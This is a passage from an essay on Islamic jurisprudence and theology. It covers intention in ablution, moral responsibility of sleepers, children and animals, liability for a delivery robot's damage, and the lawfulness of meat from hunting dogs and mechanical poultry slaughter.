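Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), a judge and philosopher from Cordoba known in Europe as Averroes, traced the disagreement to the nature of washing. In the passage that the Renascence Foundation quotes, he distinguishes two kinds of worship. Prayer is pure devotion, which people perform only to please God and for which they cannot work out a rational purpose. Washing off dirt is also worship when God commands it, but its purpose is obvious. If only pure devotion needs an intention, the schools were bound to disagree about ablution, because it resembles both kinds.

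Ablution uses water to wash parts of the body that get dirty, but its rules don't closely follow how dirty a person is. A man who breaks wind just after bathing has to wash his face, arms and feet, even though they are already clean. Hanafi manuals accept an ablution from someone with dirt under his fingernails, and they require him to wipe only a quarter of his head, which does little to clean his hair. These rules make it hard to treat ablution simply as hygiene, and they support the schools that call it devotion.

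Hanafis can defend their view without appealing to hygiene, though. Rabbani, another Hanafi teacher, argues that ablution is worship only as a means to other worship. It is a condition of prayer, and a condition has to be met, but nobody has to intend it as a condition. The same is true of facing Mecca and wearing clean clothes for prayer, and of having witnesses at a marriage. Rabbani adds that performing ablution over and over for the reward would be a sinful waste, whereas repeating prayers would not. This overstates the contrast a little, since Hanafi manuals recommend a fresh ablution in some circumstances even when the previous one is still valid.

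Ibn Rajab replies for the majority that ablution is an act of worship in its own right. The Prophet said that it wipes out the sins of whoever performs it as God commanded. Everyone agrees that an ablution without intention wipes out no sins. Ibn Rajab concludes that such an ablution is not the one God commanded, and that a prayer relying on it is invalid. He points out that other preconditions of prayer, such as covering the body, carry no comparable reward. The argument works if "as God commanded" means the minimum that prayer requires. A Hanafi could answer that the phrase means an ablution done properly, with its recommended parts, and that the man from the river has met only the minimum.

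The two sides also argue from the Quran. In the verse on ablution, God tells believers to wash when they stand for prayer. Hanafis note that he orders washing and wiping without mentioning intention, and that the Prophet did not mention it either when he taught ablution to an ignorant Bedouin. Their opponents answer that the verse means washing for the sake of prayer, just as a man told to put on his clothes when he goes to meet the prince should put them on for the meeting. The comparison may help the Hanafis more, since a man who was already dressed when the prince sent for him would not undress and dress again.

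An early interpretation preserved by Abu Dawud, and included on Hadith Unlocked, supports the stricter view. It concerns a hadith that says there is no ablution for someone who does not mention God's name over it. According to the interpretation, this refers to a person who washes without intending an ablution for prayer or a bath for sexual impurity. But "there is no ablution" could mean no valid ablution or no complete one, which is the same ambiguity as in "actions are only by intentions".

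Some of Ibn Hazm's opponents objected that if ablution needs an intention, then that intention needs another, and so on without end. Ibn Hazm answered that they required intention for prayer and would face the same regress there. In his view, God commands the intention itself, and it needs no further intention.

### Dry ablution with earth

A Muslim who cannot find water may instead wipe his face and hands with clean earth, a practice called dry ablution (tayammum). Most Hanafis require an intention for this, though they require none for washing with water.

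Their main reason is that water cleans by its nature and earth does not. Dust on the face makes a person dirtier, if anything, and purifies him only because God has said so. The act therefore has no purpose that people can see for themselves, and in Ibn Rushd's terms it belongs with prayer. Their other reason is the wording of the Quran, which tells believers to "betake yourselves" to pure earth, using a verb that means to aim for something, but tells them only to wash with water. So on the Hanafi view, a man who comes out of a river is ready to pray, but a man who comes out of a sandstorm with dust on his face and hands is not.

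Ibn Hazm thinks the Hanafis are inconsistent. He rejects all legal reasoning by analogy, but argues on their terms that they chose the wrong analogy, comparing ablution to washing off filth when they could have compared it to dry ablution, its substitute. On the verb, he says the command to wash is tied to prayer just as closely. Al-Hasan ibn Hayy, an early jurist, was consistent in the opposite direction, requiring no intention for ablution, the full bath or dry ablution.

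The Hanafi position still seems defensible, because a substitute may need something that the original does not. A cheque, for example, needs a signature, though the cash it stands in for does not.

### Acts that need no intention

Jurists disagree much less about whether removing filth requires intention. A worshipper's body, clothes and place of prayer must be free of substances such as urine. If rain rinses such a stain out of a shirt on a washing line, almost all jurists consider the shirt clean, whether or not anybody intended it.

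Ibn Hazm partly disagrees. He holds that where God has prescribed a particular way of removing some kind of filth, people must follow it and do so with intention. Otherwise, he argues, God has commanded only that people pray without filth on them, and anyone who does so has obeyed.

Jurists generally treat several other acts in this way. They are valid without intention:

- returning a deposit or seized property to its owner
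- repaying a debt
- removing filth from the body or clothes
- covering the body and facing Mecca for prayer
- leaving a sin undone

The test behind the list is roughly whether an accidental result would fully satisfy the command. If someone returns property while daydreaming, the owner still has it back. A man who never drinks wine because nobody offers him any has committed no offence. The test concerns only validity, however, and he should expect a reward only if he abstained for God's sake.

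The test also does not settle every case, because people can disagree about what God wanted. Being washed unintentionally in a river is enough if He wanted washed limbs, but not if He wanted people to wash themselves in obedience to Him. The dispute about ablution is largely about how to apply the test.

Some jurists seem to have used a different test. Ibn Rajab reports a view that the Ramadan fast, which nobody could mistake for a different fast, needs no intention at all and is therefore like returning a deposit. But that does not show that going without food is all God asked for. (Zakat is harder to place, since it is worship but also resembles a debt to the poor.)

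Even when jurists require an intention, it does not always decide what the act counts as. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad both require intention for ablution, yet they hold that if a man makes the pilgrimage to Mecca for someone else before making his own, it counts as his own. He needs to intend a pilgrimage, but the law overrides his choice of whose it is.

### Machines that repay debts and machines that pray

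Suppose a borrower sets up software to repay a loan in monthly instalments. Even if he is asleep or has forgotten about the loan when a payment falls due, the lender receives the money on time and that instalment is paid. Something has to identify the money as a repayment, since the same sum could have been a gift or a new loan, but a reference number can do that without anybody thinking about it at the time.

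The software earns no reward for making the payments, but the borrower might earn one for setting them up if he did it for God's sake, to give the lender his due. If he only wanted to avoid a late fee, the lender is just as well off, but the borrower can expect no reward.

A household washing machine also passes the test, since all that matters is whether the filth has gone. A machine that washes a person is a harder case. If one sprayed a disabled man's face, arms and feet and wiped his head before the noon prayer, a Hanafi could accept the ablution even if the man did not intend it. The other schools would require an intention from the man, not the machine. Reports differ on whether the Prophet accepted help with ablution. In one, he stopped 'Umar, who had rushed to fetch water for it, but in another a servant used to pour water for him. Hanafi manuals discourage needless help but do not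 treat the ablution as void.

A robot could perform the movements and words of the noon prayer exactly, and the prayer would still be invalid. Prayer, unlike repaying a debt or washing a shirt, has no separate result that could satisfy the command by accident. The robot's owner could not supply the intention for it, just as the mosque employee could not supply it for the recorded call to prayer. God commands particular people to pray, so even if engineers one day built a robot that really did intend to pray, its owner would still owe the noon prayer.

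## Harm done by sleepers, children and animals

Unintended harm is harder to judge than harmless events that nobody intends at the time, such as rain washing a man or software repaying a loan. Suppose a man rolls over in his sleep and smothers a small child beside him. Hanafi jurists treat this death as close to accidental killing. The man's kin group owes the child's family blood money, and he owes God an expiation, which is freeing a slave or, failing that, fasting for two months in a row. Nobody calls him a murderer, but that leaves open whether he did something evil for which he is not to blame or whether nothing evil happened at all.

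### The lifted pen

In a well-known hadith, the Prophet says that the pen, which records a person's deeds, is lifted from three people: the sleeper until he wakes, the child until puberty, and the insane person until his reason returns. The Prophet's wife 'A'isha reported the version in *Sunan Abi Dawud 4398*, which Abu Dawud put in a chapter on insane people who steal or commit another crime with a fixed punishment. In a report in Parallel Quran's *Sunan Abi Dawud*, 'Ali, the Prophet's cousin and later the fourth caliph, quotes the saying on behalf of an insane woman, who then goes free. In a fuller version, 'Umar had ordered her stoned for adultery.

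According to the commentary on Sunnah.global, the lifted pen means that God does not hold these people's sins against them. A child's good deeds can still count. A woman once held up a child and asked the Prophet whether it could make the pilgrimage, and he told her that it could and that she would have a reward. Most jurists accept the prayer and fasting of a child who understands what he is doing, although he has no duty to do either. Most also let a guardian form the intention of pilgrimage for an infant, a rare case in which one person supplies another's intention in worship. The infant will still owe a pilgrimage of his own when he grows up.

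The three people are not in quite the same position, either. A man who sleeps through the dawn prayer has not sinned but has to pray when he wakes up, whereas a child who reaches puberty does not have to make up the prayers he missed when he was younger.

The exemption fits the rule that only sane adults are accountable. *Explanation of Al-Mu'tamad in the Principles of Jurisprudence*, a commentary on an Arabic primer in verse, also requires that the person be able to understand God's commands, either by reading the texts or by asking someone. Adulthood begins at puberty, or at fifteen if puberty has not come by then. Abu Hanifa sets that limit at eighteen.

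A related argument holds that people are accountable only when they can form intentions. A command obliges a person to aim at obeying it, and nobody can aim at something he is unaware of. Someone who is unaware of what he is doing, such as a sleeper, is therefore not accountable.

### 'Abd al-Jabbar on evil without blame

The exemption protects the sleeper but does not settle whether the smothering was evil. Two schools of theology disagreed about what makes an act evil. The Mu'tazila, who began in Basra in the eighth century, believed that human reason can recognise good and evil without revelation. *Moral Agents and Their Deserts*, Vasalou's book on the school, stresses its austere belief in objective moral truths and its interest in what people deserve for their acts. The Ash'aris followed Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari (died 935), a former Mu'tazili who turned against his teachers.

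'Abd al-Jabbar (died 1025) was the leading Mu'tazili of his generation. *The Problem of Evil in Islamic Theology* (Saleh 1992) explains his views, relying heavily on George Hourani's *Islamic Rationalism*. 'Abd al-Jabbar defined an evil act as one for which a person deserves blame if he knows that it will come from him and lets it happen, unless something rules out blame.

The definition is conditional. It concerns the blame that someone would deserve if he knew what he was doing, so the person who actually did the act need not have known anything. A man who lay awake, realised that he was about to crush the child and let himself roll over would deserve blame. The sleeper has therefore done something evil, though he deserves no blame for it. Saleh reports that the school's definitions were meant to allow for evils done by small children, insane people and animals, who are generally not to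 blame for them.

'Abd al-Jabbar held that the sleeper's killing of the child is evil because it is unjust, not because of the state of mind behind it. He defined injustice as an injury that the victim does not deserve, that brings no greater benefit and prevents no greater harm, and that nobody supposes will do either. Pain alone does not make an act unjust, since a just punishment also hurts. The child did not deserve to die and gained nothing by it, and the sleeper did not suppose that the death would bring a benefit or prevent a harm.

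He argued against the view that an act is evil because somebody willed it. If that were right, people could not tell that an injury was evil until they knew whether it was willed, and an unjust injury could be good if it was involuntary. He thought the doer's rank was irrelevant too, since otherwise an injustice by a prophet or an angel would not be evil. Blame requires knowledge because knowledge gives a person the chance to avoid the act. For the same reason, he would not blame someone who could not help what they did.

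The will still makes some difference, because 'Abd al-Jabbar counts willing evil as an evil in itself, alongside lying, ingratitude and several others. A man who smothers a child on purpose has therefore done two evil things, the smothering and the willing of it, while a sleeper who smothers a child has done only the first. The man is also to blame for both.

The school considered a sleeper's movement neither good nor evil if it neither helped nor hurt anyone, because there was nothing more to it than its occurrence. This is slightly awkward, because the list of evils also includes pointlessness, and tossing about in bed looks pointless. Presumably an act counts as pointless only if the person knew what he was doing and could have had some purpose.

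By the same reasoning, if the sleeper's arm knocks a scorpion off the child's blanket, he seems to have done something good without earning any praise. Unlike Ibn Rajab's remark about the insincere peacemaker, 'Abd al-Jabbar's theory covers people who acted without intending anything.

The Basran Mu'tazila, to whom 'Abd al-Jabbar belonged, held that sleepers act, because an act requires only the power to do it, and a person keeps that power in his sleep. They used sleepers as evidence that people can act without a motive. 'Abd al-Jabbar's student Abu al-Husayn al-Basri argued that every act needs a motive, because the power to act makes two opposite acts equally possible and only a motive can determine which one occurs. He thought that sleepers have motives too, which make sense within their dreams and which they may forget on waking. That is harder to believe of a man who rolls over in a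 dreamless sleep, but Abu al-Husayn still counted what sleepers do as acts.

### The Ash'ari view

Al-Ash'ari held that God creates every human act, so he could not base responsibility on people producing their own acts. He based it instead on the difference between walking and trembling. God creates both, but a person walks because he wills to, using a power that God creates in him, whereas he cannot stop trembling even if he wants to. People are responsible only for acts like walking. A sleeper who rolls over is not struggling against the movement, as someone trembling might, but he does not will it either, so al-Ash'ari's theory gives no reason to hold him responsible.

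Up to this point the two schools agree about the sleeper, but they differ about the act. For the Ash'aris, acts are good or evil because God commands or forbids them. A sleeper is not accountable, so God has not forbidden him to roll over. It seems to follow that the smothering was not evil. It was not permitted either, because permission is also a ruling on conduct.

An Ash'ari can still call the child's death a disaster. Al-Ghazali, who belonged to this school, noted that people commonly call whatever frustrates somebody's purposes "evil". The death is evil in this sense because it frustrates the parents' purposes, but so is a flood. His explanation for why onlookers feel that something worse than a flood has occurred is that people easily imagine themselves or their families in another's place, and mistake the resulting horror for insight into the act.

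'Abd al-Jabbar had several objections to the Ash'ari account. People can know that lying is evil without knowing that anyone has forbidden it. Nobody gives God commands, so if "good" meant "commanded", God's acts could not be good. An Ash'ari might answer that God's acts are good for some other reason, but then he would have to admit that acts can be evil for reasons other than a prohibition. The sleeper raises a similar problem, since commands do not apply to him either while he sleeps.

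The Ash'aris can accept this result more easily for the sleeper than for God, because few people need the sleeper's act to be evil for their religion to make sense. But 'Abd al-Jabbar's view seems closer to how the sleeper would feel the next morning, since he would probably not think of the death as something that merely happened in his bed.

The expiation is puzzling on both accounts, because it looks like a response to sin. Hanafis explain it as a response to carelessness. Someone who kills by accident is free of the sin of killing, but he should have taken more care, and the sleeper could have chosen a different place to lie down. On this view, the sleeper's fault lies in what he did before he fell asleep, when God's commands still applied to him.

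Animals raise the same questions, but unlike sleepers they have no earlier period of responsibility to consider. In another hadith, the Prophet says that on the Day of Judgement a hornless sheep will have its retaliation against the horned sheep that butted it. On al-Nawawi's reading, this does not mean that God will hold sheep to account, because animals have no duties. He understood the retaliation as restoring balance between the two sheep, which can be just even if the horned one did nothing wrong.

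### Who pays for the damage

Jurists could decide who pays for damage without settling these questions. The lifted pen concerns sin and punishment. Damage creates a debt by a ruling of legal effect, which applies even if the person who caused it is not accountable. The Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, put the Hanafi rules into numbered articles. A child who destroys someone's property owes compensation out of the child's own property. If the child has none, the victim must wait until the child has some, because the guardian does not have to pay. The same applies to the insane.

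Jurists separate the capacity to hold rights and debts from the capacity to make binding transactions. Every human being has from birth a *dhimma*, a sort of personal account of rights and debts. A two-year-old who has inherited a house can therefore owe his aunt for a vase he broke. He cannot sell the house to pay her, because binding transactions require understanding, so his guardian has to handle the payment.

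The code also distinguishes direct from indirect damage. Someone who damages property directly has to pay even if he did not mean to, so a man who slips and breaks his neighbour's jars must pay for them. Someone who causes damage indirectly pays only if he was at fault. The usual example is a man who digs a hole in the public road without permission and has to pay when another man's animal falls into it.

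Animals have no *dhimma* and own nothing, so either a human being pays or nobody does. The Prophet said that there is no liability for an injury by a dumb beast, and the code repeats this as a maxim for animals that act of their own accord. It then makes exceptions:

- An owner pays if he sees his animal eating someone else's crops and does not stop it.
- The owner of a bull that gores or a dog that bites pays if a neighbour had warned him to tie it up.
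- A rider on a public road pays if his horse runs into something or strikes it with its head or forelegs, but not if it kicks out behind him.

The other three schools also distinguish between day and night. When a camel belonging to the Prophet's companion al-Bara' ibn 'Azib got into a garden and damaged it, the Prophet ruled that people must guard their gardens by day, and that owners of livestock are liable for what their animals damage by night. Herds normally grazed by day, when farmers could watch their land, and herdsmen were supposed to shut their animals in at night. Hanafis do not accept this rule and rely instead on the general saying about dumb beasts.

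All these rules depend on what the human being could have seen or prevented. The bull's state of mind doesn't affect what its owner owes, whether it charged in a rage or stumbled.

### A delivery robot and a shop window

Suppose a café rents a delivery robot that swerves across the pavement and breaks a shop window. Recent writers on fiqh mostly agree that the robot itself cannot owe anything. Abdul Majeed (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Felony on Oneself and Money*, prefers to treat autonomous robots like other machines and inanimate objects, since Islamic law gives legal capacity and a *dhimma* to human beings. Hamsin, Anggriawan and Jiatrahman (2023), in *Unveiling Ethical Implications*, also class AI robots as inanimate things (*jamadat*), arguing that AI can never have biological life, however sophisticated it becomes, and that only humans can hold rights and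 be liable for what they do.

The conclusion about the robot is probably right, but the argument moves too quickly from responsibility to liability. The two-year-old is not morally responsible for breaking the vase, yet he still owes for it. Being alive does not seem essential to liability either, since many jurists let a mosque or a charitable endowment own property and owe debts through its manager. A legislature could in principle give each robot a fund and make it liable up to that amount. But the money would have to come from people, and a company that contributed very little could leave the shopkeeper to pay for most of the window.

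If the robot cannot pay, who must pay under the classical rules depends on what the robot most resembles. The table extends the Hanafi rules in the Ottoman code to the broken window.

| The robot as | Classical model | Who owes for the window |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A hammer in someone's hand | Whoever was steering it, even if it was an accident |
| Inanimate thing | A leaning wall that collapses | The owner, if someone had warned him about it and he had time to act |
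| Loose animal | A bull that wanders off | Nobody, unless the owner saw the danger or had a warning |
| Animal with a rider | A horse on a public road | The person in charge, unless he could not have prevented it |

Whether the robot is compared to a wall or a loose bull makes little difference, because a warning creates liability in both cases. A report that the same model had swerved the week before would probably count as a warning. Whether anybody was in control matters much more. If an employee was steering the robot by remote control and misjudged the corner, the robot was his tool and he broke the window directly. Abdul Majeed reasons similarly about theft, and puts both the punishment and the compensation on whoever controls a robot that steals.

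Liability is harder to assign when the robot was steering itself. For accidents involving driverless cars, Abdul Majeed holds whoever was negligent responsible, whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the rental company. She relies on a rule that bases liability on possession, direct action, causing harm indirectly, or supplying a condition for it. For the delivery robot, the café might be at fault if it sent the robot out on ice against the instructions, and the rental company if it had neglected the brakes. The manufacturer might be at fault if the sensors could not detect clear glass.

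If nobody was negligent, a rule based on fault leaves the shopkeeper to bear the loss. Albada (2025), in *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, is stricter. He regards AI as a tool, attributes what it does to the person who made or directed it, and does not accept the machine's autonomy as an excuse. If this means that somebody must always pay compensation, it goes further than the classical law of animals, under which some losses stay with the victim.

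Albada's position has some support in the maxim that whoever takes the profit also bears the loss, since the café earns money from the deliveries. The comparison with a loose bull also rather favours the café, because a bull wanders off to find grass for itself, usually against its owner's wishes, whereas the robot was on the pavement only because the café had sent it there. That makes the café more like a rider than the owner of a stray, even though nobody was steering the robot.

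Paying for the window would not show that anyone had sinned or whether breaking it was evil, just as the toddler's debt does not show that he did wrong. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) approaches the moral question through theology, mainly that of the Mu'tazila. It argues that present AI systems do not meet the conditions for agency because they lack reason, soul, spirit and intention. Their output may look just like the result of a human act, but it does not have the same moral weight.

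This is convincing for praise and blame. However, 'Abd al-Jabbar's school recognised evils done by animals, which also lack the reason that makes people accountable, so a lack of reason cannot be enough to make a harm morally neutral. But animals are alive, and the Basran Mu'tazila thought that only living things have the power to act. If the robot is inanimate, then on their view it did nothing, good or evil, and somebody else's act must have broken the window.

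Under their theory of such effects, an archer who shoots an arrow and dies before it reaches its target has still killed the man it hits. By the same reasoning, whoever sent out the robot broke the window. But unlike the arrow, whose path is set by the shot, the robot may swerve because of something its sensors picked up ten minutes after it left the café. It is hard to say how much can happen between the sending and the harm before the result is no longer the sender's act.

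An Ash'ari would not have to decide this, because God has given the robot no commands and its swerve therefore has no moral value in itself. The only acts left to judge are those of the people who built the robot, hired it out or sent it down a crowded pavement.

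## Hunting dogs and slaughter machines

If a dog bites a neighbour, jurists judge its owner by what he could have prevented, but whether he may eat a hare it kills depends on what he did before it ran. Muslims may not normally eat an animal killed by a predator, but they may eat what a trained dog kills if somebody sent the dog and spoke God's name. Jurists now have to decide whether a person who starts the rotating blade in a poultry plant and speaks God's name likewise makes the meat lawful.

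That person must intend to kill the animal for food and must also say God's name aloud (tasmiya), usually in the words "In the name of God, God is greatest". Either act can occur without the other, as when a butcher intends to slaughter but forgets to speak, or a man says the words over a sheep and then lets it go.

### What 'Adi ibn Hatim asked

Verse 5:4 of the Quran permits Muslims to eat what their trained hunting animals catch for them, and tells them to mention God's name. 'Adi ibn Hatim, a companion of the Prophet who hunted with dogs, asked him about the details. Jurists built much of the law of hunting on the Prophet's answers.

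In Sacred Texts' *Hadith 1:175*, a report from al-Bukhari's collection, the Prophet tells 'Adi that he may eat what his tame dog catches if he let it loose in God's name. He must not eat game that the dog has partly eaten, because the dog hunted for itself. When 'Adi says that he sometimes finds another dog beside his own, the Prophet tells him not to eat then either, since he spoke God's name over only his own dog. In Hadith Collection's *Sahih Muslim Book 21, Hadith Number 4737*, the dog's catch counts as slaughter, so the hunter need not cut the throat of a hare that is already dead.

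This is a large concession, because verse 5:3 forbids Muslims to eat what a predator has killed. Usmani, in *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter*, quotes the commentator Ibn Kathir, who applied the ban to the prey of dogs as well as lions and wolves, even if blood had flowed from the throat. A hare killed by a hunter's dog may have exactly the same wounds as one killed by a stray, but it is lawful because of something a human being did.

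The concession ends once the hunter can do the killing himself, so if he reaches the hare while it is still alive, he has to slaughter it by hand. In *Game*, the hunting section of his *Muwatta*, Malik forbids the meat if the hunter could have slaughtered the animal in the dog's fangs or the falcon's talons but waited until it died. The Office of Al-Sistani's *Islamic Laws*, a manual from the Shi'i authority in Iraq, excuses a hunter whose prey dies while he is taking out his knife.

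Jurists therefore call hunting forced slaughter and a butcher's work voluntary slaughter. A butcher has the sheep in front of him, so he gets fewer allowances than a hunter.

### Training, sending and naming

According to the Office of Al-Sistani, a dog counts as trained if it goes when its owner sends it and stays when he restrains it. The owner need not be able to call it off once it has come close to the prey and seen it. Hanafi manuals commonly also require it to have left its catch uneaten three times. Malik heard from earlier scholars that falcons, eagles and hawks are acceptable if they understand as trained dogs do. *Hunting*, an entry in Hughes's *Dictionary of Islam*, also includes a kind of panther, while Al-Sistani accepts only dogs. According to an early Shi'i report, a hunter may train an untaught dog on the spot and send it straight away.

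Training matters because a trained dog runs in response to a person. If a man shouts "go" at a dog that would have chased the hare anyway, it is hard to say that he sent the dog.

Malik regarded it as generally agreed that a Muslim may eat game killed by a Zoroastrian's trained dog if the Muslim sent the dog. If a Zoroastrian sends a Muslim's dog, the Muslim may not eat the game unless a Muslim slaughters it. Malik compared the dog to a borrowed knife or bow. On this view, the act belongs to whoever sends the dog, regardless of who owns it or, presumably, who trained it.

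Unlike a bow, a dog can start hunting without being sent. *Hunting Dog Catching Prey on Its Own* quotes al-Baghawi, a scholar who died in 1122, as saying that Muslims unanimously consider such a kill unlawful. Others attribute this view only to a majority. Ja'far al-Sadiq, the eighth-century Shi'i imam, gave the same answer about a dog that had slipped away from its owner. Al-Nawawi compared the case to two accidents with a knife. In one, a knife falls from a man's hand and wounds some game, and in the other, a sheep rubs its throat against a blade that he happens to be holding. He ruled the meat unlawful in all three cases. The dog's desire to catch its prey made no difference, because no human being had set out to kill the animal.

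Jurists are more forgiving about the invocation. Hanafis and Malikis excuse a hunter who forgets it but forbid the game if he omits it on purpose. Hanbalis excuse a forgetful butcher but not a forgetful hunter. Al-Shafi'i preferred that the hunter say God's name and excused forgetting, reasoning that a Muslim slaughters in God's name even when he forgets to say so. Usmani disputes the conclusion many people draw, that the Shafi'i school merely recommends the invocation, because al-Shafi'i also forbade the meat of someone who omits the name out of scorn.

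The timing is flexible too, at least for the Office of Al-Sistani, which lets the hunter say God's name at any moment before the dog reaches the prey. None of these allowances applies to sending the dog, and no jurist excuses a hunter who forgot to do so.

### Whom the dog is hunting for

The last condition is that the dog catch the game for the hunter. Jurists have to judge this by what the dog does, and 'Adi's hadith gives them a test, which is whether the dog ate any of the game. This is close to what one might call a functional intention, meaning goal-directedness inferred from how something selects its actions, without any claim about what it experiences.

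The test is rough, because a dog might chase a hare for its master and then give in to hunger while it waits for him. Malik passed on a report that the Prophet's companion Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas allowed the game even if only one piece was left, and Ibn 'Umar allowed it whether or not the dog had eaten. Malikis follow these reports, while most jurists in the other three Sunni schools follow 'Adi's hadith. Al-Sistani also permits a dog that habitually eats its catch, but as a precaution he rejects one that habitually stops its owner from taking the prey. Whether the dog lets its owner take the prey seems a better test of whom it is hunting for than whether it eats.

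### When the hunt goes differently

A dog may set off by itself and run faster when its owner notices and urges it on. Hanafis and Hanbalis accept the kill if the owner's shout made the dog speed up, apparently because the chase then became partly the owner's. On the stronger view among Shafi'is, the kill is not accepted because the dog is still hunting on its own. The Office of Al-Sistani also tells the hunter to leave the meat, as a precaution. On the stricter view, the hunter can still say the invocation after the dog has set off, but urging it on at that point does not count as sending it.

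The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama, whom Usmani quotes, considers the game lawful if the hunter spoke God's name with one animal in mind and the dog caught another. Al-Sistani agrees, and considers both animals lawful if the dog catches both.

Ibn Qudama explains this by what the invocation attaches to. A hunter usually cannot say it over a deer before the deer dies, so he says it over the dog or the arrow. If he then shoots a different arrow, the game is unlawful. A butcher, by contrast, says it over the sheep. He may then change knives but not sheep, because the words apply only to the animal he intended to slaughter when he said them.

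Malik was stricter about hunting and forbade the meat if a dog sent after a particular animal took another, because the hunter had never intended to hunt the animal it took. Hanafis reply that nobody can train a dog to take only what its master points at, and that the hunter's purpose was to get game. They consider an intention to catch something suitable specific enough.

If a dog that nobody sent joins the hunt, the game is unlawful, but the reports differ on why. In al-Bukhari's version, the reason is that nobody had spoken God's name over the second dog. In *The Book of Hunting, Slaughter, and what may be Eaten*, from the collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, the Prophet's reason is that 'Adi does not know which of the dogs killed the animal. This second reason would not apply if 'Adi had watched his own dog make the kill alone, and neither would apply if another Muslim had sent the second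 dog and spoken God's name over it.

The Prophet reasoned similarly about arrows. According to *Hunting*, a hunter who loses sight of an animal he has shot may eat it if he later finds only the mark of his own arrow, but not if he finds it drowned. He must know that his shot killed the animal, but he need not keep watching or thinking about it after he shoots.

If several people send a dog together and one of them deliberately doesn't say God's name, the Office of Al-Sistani forbids eating the game, even if the others say it. The same applies if one dog in a pack is untrained.

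### A knife that turns all day

In the poultry plants that Usmani visited in Canada, South Africa and Réunion, chickens hang by their legs from a moving rail that carries them through cold water. Some plants run an electric current through the water to stun them. A rotating knife then cuts their necks, and other machines pluck, clean and pack them. *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter* describes a machine that kills up to 100,000 birds a day and is stopped only when necessary.

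ul Haq (2012), in *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter*, written for a conference of American imams, finds little or no guidance on such matters in the traditional books. Jurists therefore argue from what those books contain about butchers and hunters.

They first have to decide whether slaughter is the kind of act that needs any of this. The reformers Muhammad 'Abduh and Rashid Rida held that it was an ordinary act, which people may do as they like. If they were right, a clean cut might be enough, just as rain can clean a stained shirt without anyone intending it. Usmani calls this a serious error. He argues that because animals have souls and feel pain, one would expect God to forbid killing them for food, and that people who follow God's method acknowledge His permission as a gift. He also infers from the ban on gored animals that somebody must cut the throat deliberately, since a gored sheep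 can bleed from the same place and remain forbidden.

This gives the invocation a purpose that a loudspeaker could not serve, because a loudspeaker has received no gift to acknowledge. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which later ruled on prayer behind a broadcast, says in its resolution *Animal Slaughters* (1997) that a recorded invocation cannot replace a spoken one. The slaughterer must be a sane Muslim, Jew or Christian of suitable age. He must use a sharp blade and say God's name at the start, though the meat is still lawful if he forgets the invocation.

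The resolution prefers slaughter by hand but allows machines for poultry if these conditions are met. It also allows one invocation to cover several animals, but someone must repeat it if anything interrupts the process. In May 2025, the academy took up slaughter again in *Resolution No. 263 (8/26) Stunning Birds and Animals Before Slaughter* (2025), but postponed a decision on stunning.

### Starter, bystander or nobody

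The academy's conditions refer to "the person performing the slaughter", but with a machine it is unclear who that is. Usmani first considers the person who switches it on. He reasons that a machine has no intellect, so people attribute what it does to its user. This fits Malik's comparison of the dog to a borrowed bow.

Some plants station a Muslim beside the knife to say God's name as the birds go by. Usmani objects that this man did not start the machine, turn the knife or bring the chickens to it. Al-Kawthari (2017), in *Mechanical Animal Slaughter*, a fatwa on the website of the British halal certifier HMC, compares him to someone who happens to walk past a butcher at work. Al-Kawthari also asks whose slaughter it would be if one bystander said God's name and another said some other name.

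*A Research on Mechanical Slaughter* takes a third position, that no human slaughters the chickens. In that case they would be unlawful whatever anyone said over them, because all the jurists in this dispute require a human slaughterer.

The person who starts the machine seems the best candidate. He can have a general intention to slaughter every bird that comes down the line, even one that reaches the plant six hours after he pressed the button. Most jurists accept a hunter's equally general intention to catch game, though he has often never seen the hare that his dog brings back. Usmani does not deny that the starter can have such an intention. His main objection is to the invocation, because the starter says it once and the birds die one after another for the rest of the day.

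A plant could answer the complaint that the bystander has no connection with the slaughter by giving him a pedal and letting the blade turn only while he pressed it. He would then be running the knife himself, but he would still have to keep up with the line.

### How many birds one invocation covers

Usmani and al-Kawthari both require a separate invocation for each animal, shortly before its death. Their classical authorities make one exception, for a man who lays one sheep on top of another and kills both with a single stroke. If he speaks once and kills them in turn, only the first is lawful. The Hanafi jurist al-Haskafi explained that repeating the act requires repeating the words. Ibn Qudama likewise rejected slaughter by a butcher who says God's name on seeing a flock, then picks out a sheep and kills it without speaking again.

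The academy's rule makes sense only if an uninterrupted run counts as one act. This view has some merit, because the starter performed only one action, pressing a button. But birds that pass the knife one by one look more like the sheep killed in turn than the sheep killed with one stroke. The dispute depends on whether jurists count acts by what the person did or by how many animals died.

The difference is large at industrial speeds. Al-Kawthari reports lines that kill up to 140 chickens a minute, or 8,400 an hour. The table shows how each rule applies to one hour on such a line, assuming that the birds die one at a time and that a worker needs two seconds to say the words.

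| Rule | Birds one invocation covers | Birds covered in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate invocation for each bird, but the starter speaks only once | 1 | 1 |
| Separate invocation for each bird, if a worker at the knife could count as the slaughterer | 1 | About 1,800 |
| The academy's rule, with no interruption | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| The academy's rule, with a stop after 20 minutes and no second invocation | 2,800 | 2,800 |
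| The rule for hunting dogs, if it applied to machines | 8,400 | 8,400 |

At this speed, the machine would take about twelve hours to kill 100,000 birds. Under the academy's rule, a single sentence spoken at six in the morning could cover a bird that died just before six in the evening.

The worker at the knife would miss about 6,600 birds an hour even if he never paused. But Usmani saw the man in the Canadian plant leave his place for half an hour or more at a time. On al-Kawthari's line, 4,200 chickens would go by in half an hour.

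The resolution does not define an interruption. A stop for lunch would presumably end the run, but a jam that a worker clears in ten seconds might not. Classical jurists allowed a butcher to drink some water or return a greeting between the invocation and the cut, and left it to ordinary people to judge when a delay had become long. That standard would help with short jams, but it is less helpful to the academy over a whole day, because the jurists were measuring the time between the words and the animal's death, and twelve hours is long even if the machine ran throughout.

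It is also unclear whether the run ends when the person who said the invocation goes home. The hunting rules suggest that it need not, because nobody requires the hunter to keep his mind on the deer. But if that person is the slaughterer, it would be odd for a colleague to restart the machine relying on his invocation, because the colleague would then have set the blade going and would need his own intention and invocation.

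### Certifiers and diners

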